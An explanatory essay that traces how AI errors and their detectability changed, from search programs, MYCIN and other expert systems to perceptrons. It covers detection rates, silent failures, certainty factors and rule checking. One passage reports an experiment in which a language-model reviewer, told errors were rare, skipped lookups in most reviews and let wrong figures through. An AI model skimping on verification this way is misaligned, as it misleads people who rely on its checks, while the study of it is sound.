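# How AI errors changed from rule-based systems to neural networks to transformers

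## What an error is and what makes one easy to find

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems for tasks that ordinarily require human judgement, such as diagnosing a disease, recognising a face or translating a letter. All these systems make mistakes, and the typical mistakes have changed since the 1950s because engineers have changed how they build them. Many people now think the newer mistakes are harder to notice. Testing that view requires a few definitions, starting with the systems.

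From the 1950s to the 1980s, much of AI was symbolic, meaning that people wrote down facts and rules and a program reasoned with them step by step. The best-known products were expert systems, which apply a specialist's if-then rules to a narrow domain, such as the diagnosis of infections. Researchers built the first ones around 1970, and companies adopted them widely in the 1980s.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. The network has no hand-written rules. A training procedure runs many examples through it and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples closely enough. Small trained networks date from the late 1950s. Deep networks, which stack many layers of units, became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012.

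The transformer is a neural network design from 2017 that relates all parts of an input to each other through a mechanism called attention. Whatever holds for neural networks in general therefore holds for transformers. Transformers are the basis of large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually train them further to follow instructions.

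In *Likewise! AI Presumption*, published in Communications of the ACM, computer science lecturer Robin K. Hill writes that expert systems suffered from "sterility" and that transformers are prone to "startling departures from truth". Hill offers an opinion without data, but it is common to contrast old programs that could do too little with new ones that produce false output.

### Errors, error rates and detection rates

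An output is wrong only in relation to a task. If someone asks for a company's revenue in the last quarter and receives its revenue for the year to date, the answer is an error even if the figure was copied correctly from the accounts.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) makes the same point about computer systems in general. It judges a failure against what the system is for, not against the written specification, because a program can follow its specification exactly and still be useless if the specification described the job badly. People therefore sometimes recognise a failure only by its consequences, and they can disagree about whether one occurred. (The paper reserves "error" for a bad state inside the machine and calls the wrong result a "failure". Here "error" means the wrong result.) *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo,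 2026), a preprint on the time that AI saves, uses a practical definition, counting as a defect anything the task's owner would send back.

A system's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of those wrong answers that a person or an automatic check catches before anyone relies on them. The detection rate depends on the checker as much as on the system, so the same system can have a high detection rate in a laboratory and a low one in a busy office.

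Nobody can count the errors that everyone missed, so researchers usually measure detection by planting errors and counting how many a checker finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the tools caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People do not necessarily do better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

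Such figures may not hold for natural errors, which may be harder to spot than planted ones. Litvak also did not count false alarms. A detection rate means little without that count, because a reviewer who marked every sentence as wrong would catch every error.

### Four properties that make an error easy to find

The easiest errors to find are those where the failure shows itself. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), which deals with ordinary software, sorts failures by who can notice them. Some the program reports; some end in a crash that no user could miss; some the program repairs unseen. In a silent failure the program carries on, and a user without special knowledge sees nothing amiss. The study's example is a flight simulator that reproduces flight conditions imprecisely. A silent error in an AI system is of this last kind: a wrong output that carries no sign of being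 wrong, such as a refusal, a crash, garbled text or low stated confidence. (Engineers do not all use the word this way. For Avižienis and colleagues a "silent failure" is one in which the system delivers nothing at all.)

An error is also easier to find when it occurs where a user expects difficulty. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* observes that people's mistakes tend to lie at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus, so a supervisor can guess which work to check. According to the same essay, language models' mistakes are spread more evenly over easy and hard subjects, which would leave the supervisor with no such guide. This contrast doesn't come from an experiment, but it matters for detection because checkers with limited time have to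 choose where to look.

Some errors have a cause that an engineer can locate inside the system. When a rule-based program gives a wrong answer, the engineer can list the rules it applied and check each one. If a rule is wrong, every other case in which the program used it becomes suspect. A neural network has no such list, because the cause is usually spread over a great many weights that mean nothing individually. The difference is one of degree, because large conventional programs can also have what Avižienis and colleagues call "elusive" faults, which cause trouble only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. Being able to locate causes also helps engineers far more than users, because a nurse who receives bad advice from a readable set of rules has no reason to read them.

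Finally, the right answer may be quick to check. Finding two numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but confirming that 89 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. Many tasks take longer to check. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings, that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Finding and fixing the errors took the first analyst an extra twenty-eight minutes, and many people will skip checking when it takes a long time.

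### Counting the errors that remain

The number of errors that reach the person relying on the answers depends on both rates:

undetected errors = answers × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The error rate alone can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. An older system gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and its users catch 190 of the errors, leaving 10. A newer system also gives 1,000 answers, of which only 30 are wrong, but its users catch 12, leaving 18. The error rate fell by a factor of almost seven, from 20% to 3%, but the share of errors that users miss rose twelvefold, from 5% to 60%, so more errors remain. To leave fewer errors than the older system, users of the newer one would have to catch more than 20 of its 30 errors.

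The example proves only that such an outcome is possible, since a lower error rate does not have to bring a lower detection rate. But Lijo gives a reason to expect the two to fall together, using a simple model of a worker who checks drafts and wants to waste as little time as possible overall.

Let *q* be the probability that a draft contains an error. A worker needs on average κ minutes to find an error, and the chance of still having missed it after *V* minutes is e^(−V/κ). An error caught in time takes *R* minutes to repair, and a missed one takes *c* minutes to deal with later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an undiscovered error remains, *q* × e^(−V/κ), is greater than κ/(*c* − *R*). A sensible worker stops when the chance falls to that threshold. Because the threshold does not depend on *q*, the same share of drafts goes out with an error however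 good the system is, as long as it is bad enough to be worth checking at all.

Lijo's illustration sets κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, which puts the stopping point at about 0.85%. With these values and the error rates from the invented example, a worker would spend about 16 minutes on each draft from the system that is wrong 20% of the time, and catch 96% of its errors. The worker would spend about 6 minutes on each draft from the system that is wrong 3% of the time, and catch 72%. Either way, 8 or 9 errors per thousand drafts go uncaught, so the better system saves time but doesn't improve the quality of the checked drafts. Faster checking, by contrast, lowers κ and so reduces the number of uncaught errors.

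The exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo reports that it fails under other shapes. The model also assumes that κ is the same for both systems. If the better system's errors take longer to find, κ rises, and more of them go undetected than before. Whether large models have had that effect is disputed.

### The claim and its four possible causes

The claim to be tested is that large models made errors harder to detect. OpenAI said this of its own product in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024): as models advance, "ChatGPT becomes more accurate and its mistakes become more subtle", and its human raters then have trouble spotting inaccuracies. OpenAI trained a second model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. Reviewers with its help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, so unaided reviewers were missing errors they could have caught.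 But OpenAI gave the increasing subtlety of mistakes as its reason for the work and did not test it by comparing older models with newer ones.

Two years later the claim had reached the general press. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less, meaning that they produce fewer fluent statements that are false or baseless. But it also reported that the remaining false answers sound convincing, and that people who trust the tools check them less. This version combines an explanation about the output with one about the reader. Altogether, at least four things could lower a detection rate.

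One possible reason errors are hard to find is opacity, since nobody can read the reasons for an answer from a neural network's weights. AIwire's *Using AI to Fix AI* (2024), a trade-press report on CriticGPT, says that the "black-box nature" of many AI tools makes their mistakes extremely difficult to catch and understand. OpenAI's account of the same work attributes the difficulty to subtle mistakes and complex tasks, and does not mention opacity. If opacity makes errors harder to detect as well as to repair, checkers who can see a system's workings should catch more errors than checkers who see only its answers.

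Plausibility is different from opacity, although people often confuse the two. A language model is trained to produce text that resembles other text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that such training would produce errors even if every sentence in the training data were correct. The false sentences have the same grammar and tone as the true ones. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of an AI company, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines". But a rule-based program whose code is fully open to inspection can also produce plausible errors, such as a form letter that gives the wrong sum in a perfect sentence.

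Errors can also be hard to find because the task itself is hard to check. People ask large models for work that no expert system could attempt, such as long programs and literature reviews, and this work would be slow to check no matter who did it. OpenAI concedes that if a task is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the result. Because this difficulty comes from the task rather than the model, a fair comparison of an old and a new system would give both the same task.

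The last possible cause is that reviewers become less watchful as errors become rarer. Psychologists who study visual search call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of trials contained one as when 50% did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. Majority votes among seven students did slightly worse, because pooling judgements increases errors when most people are wrong.

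The effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. None of these people were looking for an AI system's errors, and reading a report for false statements is quite different from scanning a picture for a shape. The effect probably carries over to checking AI output, but this is unproven.

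Reviewers can also choose to check less. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes automation bias, the tendency of people who work with a reliable machine to verify its work less and less. Lijo tested something similar by having a language model, rather than a person, review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The drafts were the same in both conditions, and the model corrected every wrong figure its lookups exposed, so the missed errors came entirely from checking less. The experiment shows this mechanism clearly, but it is poor evidence about people because it used a single machine reviewer whose instructions specified the costs of checking.

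### Why the remaining errors are harder to see in any system

Even without the four causes, errors would seem harder to find over time because developers fix the ones they can see. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains how this happens in ordinary software. A program starts with many faults, some of which cause failures often and some almost never. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first in testing, and programmers remove them. The remaining faults cause failures less often and are harder to find.

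Between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew nearly fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. The software tester Boris Beizer wrote in a 1990 textbook that every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the method cannot catch. He called this related pattern the pesticide paradox (excerpted in textarcana, 2011, *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*).

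Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with how often a fault causes a failure. Whether developers fix a fault also depends on how noticeable the failure is. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that delivers language models to users, observes that failures that set off alarms get fixed, while silent ones pass every routine check and persist. One example is a service that drops part of a conversation and still reports success. Silent failures are also scarce in engineers' records, because failures that nobody notices don't get written down.

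This selection can create the appearance of a trend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 obvious errors and 20 silent ones in every 1,000 answers, and its developers then eliminate 90 of the obvious ones. Silent errors rise from a sixth of the total to two thirds, so users will correctly say that the typical mistake is now harder to spot, even though the system makes as many silent errors as before. A rising share of silent errors is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of system produces more of them. Showing that it does requires comparing the number of silent errors per thousand answers, on the same task, before and after the change.

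## Hand-written rules and expert systems, 1950s to 1980s

Most AI programs of the 1950s and 1960s solved problems by search. A programmer supplied a starting position, a set of permitted moves and a description of the goal, and the program tried sequences of moves until one reached the goal. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957, searched this way for logical proofs and solutions to puzzles, using rules of thumb to decide which moves to try first.

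If each position offers *b* moves and the solution is *d* moves long, there are *b*^*d* sequences to try. If *b* is 10, a computer that tries 1,000 sequences a second needs about 17 minutes to try every sequence of six moves, almost 12 days for nine moves, and about 32 years for twelve. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three moves further in the same time. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Because of it, a search program typically failed by running out of time or memory before it found an answer, so the failure was obvious to the user.

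In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), a review commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion for many of the field's disappointments. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on realistic ones unless people built in a great deal of knowledge about each problem. British funding for AI shrank after his report, as American funding for rule-based translation had after the ALPAC report of 1966.

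ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, held typed conversations, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in the user's sentence, swapped "my" for "your", and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". This was a coverage failure, meaning that no rule applied to the input, but to the user it looked like patient listening. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA made few factual claims, so it had few chances to get facts wrong. Still, people credited it with understanding it did not have, even though the program was simple enough for anyone to inspect.

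### How MYCIN reasoned

Some researchers had already begun to give programs the kind of knowledge that Lighthill thought necessary. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes their move from seeking one general problem-solving method to building programs around large stores of knowledge about a single subject. A program might in principle have learned this knowledge from examples, but Davis notes that in many fields nobody had collected any. The researchers interviewed specialists instead.

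MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, advised doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis. A doctor often has to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory identifies the bacterium, so the program had to reason from partial evidence. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collected nearly a decade of experiments with MYCIN and related programs, including several that went badly. By then MYCIN had about 500 rules.

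Rule 9 is typical. If an organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain) and spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. The number 0.8 in the rule expresses the strength of this evidence.

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it started from a question and worked back to the facts that would answer it. To identify an organism, the program collected all the rules for determining identity and tried them one after another. Each condition in a rule became a new question, which might require more rules to answer. When the program reached a fact that only the doctor could supply, such as the result of a stain, it asked the doctor for it.

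The doctor could also ask questions. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays Rule 37. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is evidence with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN displays the rule for which it needs to identify the family.

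A user could type HOW next to an established fact to see where it came from. For example, MYCIN had inferred the organism's relationship to oxygen from Rule 27. The stain result came from the doctor's answer to an earlier question, so MYCIN's explanation was "You said so". MYCIN could give these explanations because it recorded every rule it tried, whether the rule succeeded and, if not, why.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a missing rule

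Davis wrote a companion program, TEIRESIAS, that used this record to help specialists repair MYCIN's rules. In his example, MYCIN attributes a blood infection to two bacteria, *Escherichia coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objects that the list should include a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus* but not *Pseudomonas*.

TEIRESIAS starts with the bacterium that should not have appeared and displays the rule responsible, Rule 184. This rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative rod of unknown family that grows with or without oxygen. The expert accepts the rule but replies that MYCIN should have identified the family, which was Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays two rules that could have established the family and marks the condition that made each one fail. According to the expert, both rules are correct and neither should have applied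 to this patient, so the only remaining explanation is that a rule is missing.

The expert types the missing rule in English. TEIRESIAS mistranslates it at first, and the expert corrects the translation one clause at a time. When MYCIN runs the case again, all three mistakes are gone. Rule 184 no longer applies because the family has been established. Another rule, which had failed earlier because it needed the family, now adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* to the list.

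The example went smoothly partly because Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule. He expected the method to work best on a nearly finished rule base, since an early one may lack whole areas of the subject. The tracing also began only after an expert had recognised a wrong answer. If a doctor who did not suspect the error had typed HOW, MYCIN would have displayed only Rule 184, which was correct.

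An expert system could also give a wrong answer when it lacked knowledge, rather than no answer. MYCIN had no rule to establish the organism's family, and Rule 184 treated the unknown family as a reason to suspect *Pseudomonas*. The error was silent because MYCIN's wrong conclusion was specific and followed from a reasonable-looking rule.

### Certainty factors and double counting

The numbers on MYCIN's rules are called certainty factors. They run from −1 to 1 and express how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them as follows:

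combined certainty = *x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

The first rule raises belief from 0 to *x*, and the second raises it by a fraction *y* of the remaining distance to 1. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) illustrates this with a homeowner whose two neighbours call to say his burglar alarm is ringing. One neighbour is a practical joker, so his call counts for 0.5, and the other is more reliable, so hers counts for 0.9. Together the calls give a belief of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

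The formula works well enough if the two rules rest on separate evidence. But if an engineer enters a rule with a factor of 0.6, and a colleague later enters the same rule in slightly different words, both rules apply to the same patients and the program computes 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. The certainty has risen by 0.24 without any new evidence about the patient. In general, *n* rules of equal strength *x* produce a certainty of 1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*, so ten weak rules of 0.3 produce 0.97.

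Removing duplicate rules does not solve the problem, because different rules can depend on the same source. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reporters each report that thousands of people have died in the Chernobyl disaster. Together, the reports should be very convincing if they are independent, but much less so if all three reporters relied on the same telephone interview. The formula gives the same result in both cases.

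Rules that are each sensible can also combine to produce wrong conclusions, so an engineer who checked them one by one would not find the error. In Heckerman's example, a homeowner's program treats a ringing alarm as evidence of a burglary and an earthquake as evidence that the alarm is ringing. When the homeowner hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, the program raises its estimate that the alarm is ringing. It therefore also raises its estimate of a burglary, even though the earthquake is an innocent explanation for the alarm. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries creates a new mistake, because the program would then lower its estimate of a burglary even if nobody had reported an alarm. Avoiding both mistakes requires a rule for every combination of observations.

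MYCIN's developers met a related problem in practice. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, describes a conclusion supported by eight or nine rules, with a combined certainty of about 0.999. The original program subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, so a single opposing rule of 0.8 reduced the certainty to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded anything below 0.2, so one opposing rule could cancel any amount of support. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions, and in about 1977 the developers changed the formula to divide the difference by one minus the smaller of the two numbers. In this example, the result is 0.199/0.2, or just over 0.99.

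The developers continued to find MYCIN's decisions excellent despite the change from almost nothing to near certainty. One reason is that the program recommended drugs against all the leading candidates instead of having to pick one, so an inflated number often made no difference to the treatment. According to the chapter, a program required to name the one most likely disease would have been harder to defend.

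### Checking a rule base for gaps and contradictions

Testing a rule base on sample cases reveals only the errors that those cases trigger. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, observed that a rule base can rarely be guaranteed free of errors, even after hundreds of test runs. They therefore wrote a program that checked the rules themselves for four types of error.

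| Error | Definition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules apply in the same situation and give different results | The answer may depend on which rule the program tries first |
| Redundancy | Two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result | Double counting, if the system uses certainty factors; otherwise no harm until someone edits only one of the rules |
| Subsumption | Two rules give the same result, but one has additional conditions | Double counting, unless the expert wanted the stricter rule to add weight |
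| Missing rule | The situation calls for a conclusion, but no rule supplies it | No answer, or a wrong answer from a rule that takes the gap as evidence |

They tried the checker on ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on experimental chemotherapy. One set of its rules determined the dose of Cytoxan within a particular combination of drugs. The dose depended on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts were good enough for a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Together these made eight possible cases. An engineer had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the change had introduced errors.

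The checker listed all eight cases with the rules that applied to each. In the four cases with good blood counts, a default rule supplied a dose if no other rule did. In the four with poor blood counts, the patient needs a reduced dose, but two of these cases had no rule, and in another, Rules 600 and 69 gave different doses. The checker also found that Rules 667 and 67 were redundant.

ONCOCIN stopped as soon as one rule supplied a dose, so a doctor whose patient fell into the conflicting case would have seen a single dose and no sign of the conflict, which the engineer could see at once in the table. During ONCOCIN's development, such tables also showed where the cancer specialist had overlooked rules.

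Requiring a rule for every combination of conditions caused false alarms, because some combinations, such as a pregnant man, are impossible. A person had to dismiss these alarms. The checker also could not detect medical errors. If the specialist had entered a dangerous dose for all eight cases, the table would still have passed as complete and free of contradictions.

Exhaustive checking also becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows, because of the same combinatorial explosion that had stopped search programs from finding answers. With 30 yes-or-no conditions there are 2^30 cases, or about 1.07 billion, and an expert who judged one case per second without a break would need 34 years.

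Suwa and colleagues kept their tables small by grouping rules only if they determined the same quantity in the same context. They could do this because ONCOCIN treated every fact as certain, so each patient fell into exactly one row of a table. MYCIN's facts came with degrees of certainty, so a patient could partly match several rows. Davis pointed out that it was unclear what should count as an inconsistency in that kind of rule base.

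### The blinded test of MYCIN

Checking the final advice avoids these difficulties if someone can tell good advice from bad. MYCIN's developers had tried this for blood infections, but the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) designed a stricter test of the program's advice on meningitis, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

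A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The researchers gave the same case summaries to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. Each proposed a treatment for every patient. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions, which appeared in random order and in a uniform format. The raters did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

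| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. With ten cases, this supports the claim that the program performed about as well as specialists, but not that it was better than all of them. The researchers considered the small number of cases the study's main weakness. Adding more would have been hard, because every evaluator already had to analyse ten complicated cases and rate 100 treatments.

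The scores also show how hard it was to say what counted as an error. The evaluators rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions and an average of 44.5% of those from the Stanford specialists. MYCIN failed to win majority approval in three cases, each time because it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators had also chosen penicillin. Four others wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

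A firmer test is whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN's treatments passed this test in all ten cases, as did those of three faculty members and the hospital's own doctors. But a doctor at the bedside could not have used this test, because the laboratory result came after the treatment decision. The task itself therefore made MYCIN's advice hard to check, even though doctors could inspect its reasoning.

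### Outside the intended scope

All ten patients had meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered in detail, so the evaluation did not test how the program behaved outside its subject. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took up this question in his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits.

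McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, he wrote, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. Cholera kills people through the loss of fluid from diarrhoea, and MYCIN had no rules about that. The program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death.

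McCarthy contrasted the cholera case with what happened when a user typed the name of a bacterium that became known only after MYCIN was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease. MYCIN printed "unrecognized response". Both failures arose from missing knowledge, but only the failure on an unknown name was visible. The cholera bacterium was in MYCIN's vocabulary, so the consultation ran normally and ended with a recommendation in the usual format. MYCIN could not detect that its rules covered only part of the patient's problem.

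The omission might not have harmed anyone. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for advice on it. Some of the experts he consulted thought MYCIN was unusable outside experiments because it did not know its limitations. He suspected that this view came partly from programmers' habit of regarding users as idiots. The disagreement depends on how much the user knows. A physician would easily catch the omission, but people who already know the answer have less need of an expert system.

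### Rules without reasons

Engineers could read every rule in MYCIN, which should have made a faulty rule easy to spot. William Clancey inadvertently tested that assumption when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), he reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

Rule 543 lists *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas* (0.1) as possible causes of bacterial meningitis when the patient takes corticosteroids and only circumstantial evidence is available. A student who asks WHY the program requests information about steroids will see this rule. But the program cannot explain what steroids have to do with these bacteria, because nobody recorded the reason. Clancey points out that a human expert who knows the justification for a rule can also recognise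 the unusual patient for whom it should be broken. Readers who have only the rule must trust it or work out its justification themselves.

MYCIN's rule base also didn't record which parts of its ordering were deliberate. The order of the conditions within a rule sometimes reflected a strategy, such as establishing that a patient has meningitis before asking what kind it is. But MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, which was arbitrary. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, MYCIN's rule format generally made no distinction between definitions, causes, statistical correlations and chance associations.

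These omissions made errors harder to recognise even for people who knew the system. Davis recalls that MYCIN's own experts occasionally looked at an old rule "in astonishment" because it seemed to make very little sense. They could not tell whether it was a mistake or a fix for a problem everyone had since forgotten. TEIRESIAS therefore prompted people for a written reason whenever they added or changed a rule. Clancey found that people other than the original authors had difficulty modifying the rule set. He later wrote that a more accurate label for the listing would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

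Missing rules were even harder to find by reading. TEIRESIAS could show, for instance, that MYCIN had only two rules for recognising an infection of the heart's lining. But Davis explains that three or four rules may cover everything there is to know about one subject, while a hundred may be too few for another. He found no easy way to tell from a rule base alone what it lacked.

Errors in expert systems were often hard to recognise, even though the rules were readable. MYCIN's developers never carried out their original plan to test it on hospital wards, and they retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978. As a result, nobody knows how many of its errors doctors would have caught in daily work, or how that rate would compare with the rate for users of later systems.

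### Why confidence in expert systems fell

The most persistent problem was getting knowledge into the program, which researchers called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. They had noticed it at Stanford in the 1960s while building DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, reports that the programmers gave DENDRAL only the facts they expected it to need. New test cases then kept exposing missing facts.

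MYCIN's developers built its rule base by repeating a slow cycle. An expert proposed a rule, an engineer translated it and reran old cases to see whether it had broken anything, and the expert then tried new cases until another problem appeared. The developers had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor, and they sometimes had to understand how the program would use the new rule. Adding a rule therefore required some knowledge of the existing ones, which became harder to keep track of as the rule base grew.

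The largest commercial example was XCON, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1980. Digital's customers ordered computers as sets of parts, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together. Its mistakes were easier to catch than MYCIN's, since a technician would notice a missing cable when assembling the computer. But Digital had to keep updating the rules as it released new products. XCON started with fewer than 1,000 rules. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and roughly half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). Each change could create a conflict with other rules or leave a gap.

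XCON still performed well enough for Digital to keep using it, and the company estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Digital could justify the expense of maintaining XCON because the company configured a great many computers and employed specialists to update the rules. Companies with fewer decisions to automate had the same kind of maintenance to do but less to gain from it. In the second half of the 1980s, many buyers discovered that without constant upkeep, an expert system would keep giving advice based on outdated rules.

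Hardware contributed to the decline too. Many expert systems ran on expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp, and the market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. But cheaper computers did not reduce the hours that experts and engineers spent writing and repairing rules. Interest grew again in programs that learned from examples, an approach researchers had first tried in the 1950s with simple networks called perceptrons.

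## Small trained models, 1957 to 2011

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1957. It sorts examples into two classes, such as pictures that contain a square and pictures that don't. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights only after an error. After a wrong "no", it raises the weights of the inputs that were switched on, and after a wrong "yes", it lowers them.

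Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied what this procedure could learn. They note in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that a perceptron can learn any distinction that some setting of its weights can represent. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they proved that no such setting exists for some simple tasks.

### Why a perceptron cannot compute XOR

The best-known example is "exclusive or", or XOR. The right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on, and "no" if neither or both are. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. A perceptron that got all four cases right would have to meet four conditions:

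| Inputs that are on | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| Only the first | Yes | *w*₁ > *t* |
| Only the second | Yes | *w*₂ > *t* |
| Both | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the conditions for the two "yes" cases gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*. So *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than *t*, but the last row requires the opposite.

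In a picture of the same proof, the four cases are the corners of a square, with the two "yes" cases at opposite corners. To classify all four correctly, a perceptron would need a straight line with both "yes" corners on one side and both "no" corners on the other. The centre of the square is halfway between the "yes" corners, so it would have to be on their side of the line. But it is also halfway between the "no" corners, so it would have to be on their side too, which means no such line exists.

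A perceptron can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. An engineer can work this out before building one, and anyone who trains one will see it, because the perceptron always gets at least one training example wrong and its weights never settle.

Minsky and Papert also showed that perceptrons whose parts each examine only a few points of a picture cannot tell whether a figure is connected. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course chapter, many people came to believe that neural networks in general could not learn complex patterns, although the book's proofs were about single-layer perceptrons. The critique made neural networks unpopular for a time, according to Lehigh University's page on *Perceptrons*.

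### How backpropagation removed the limit

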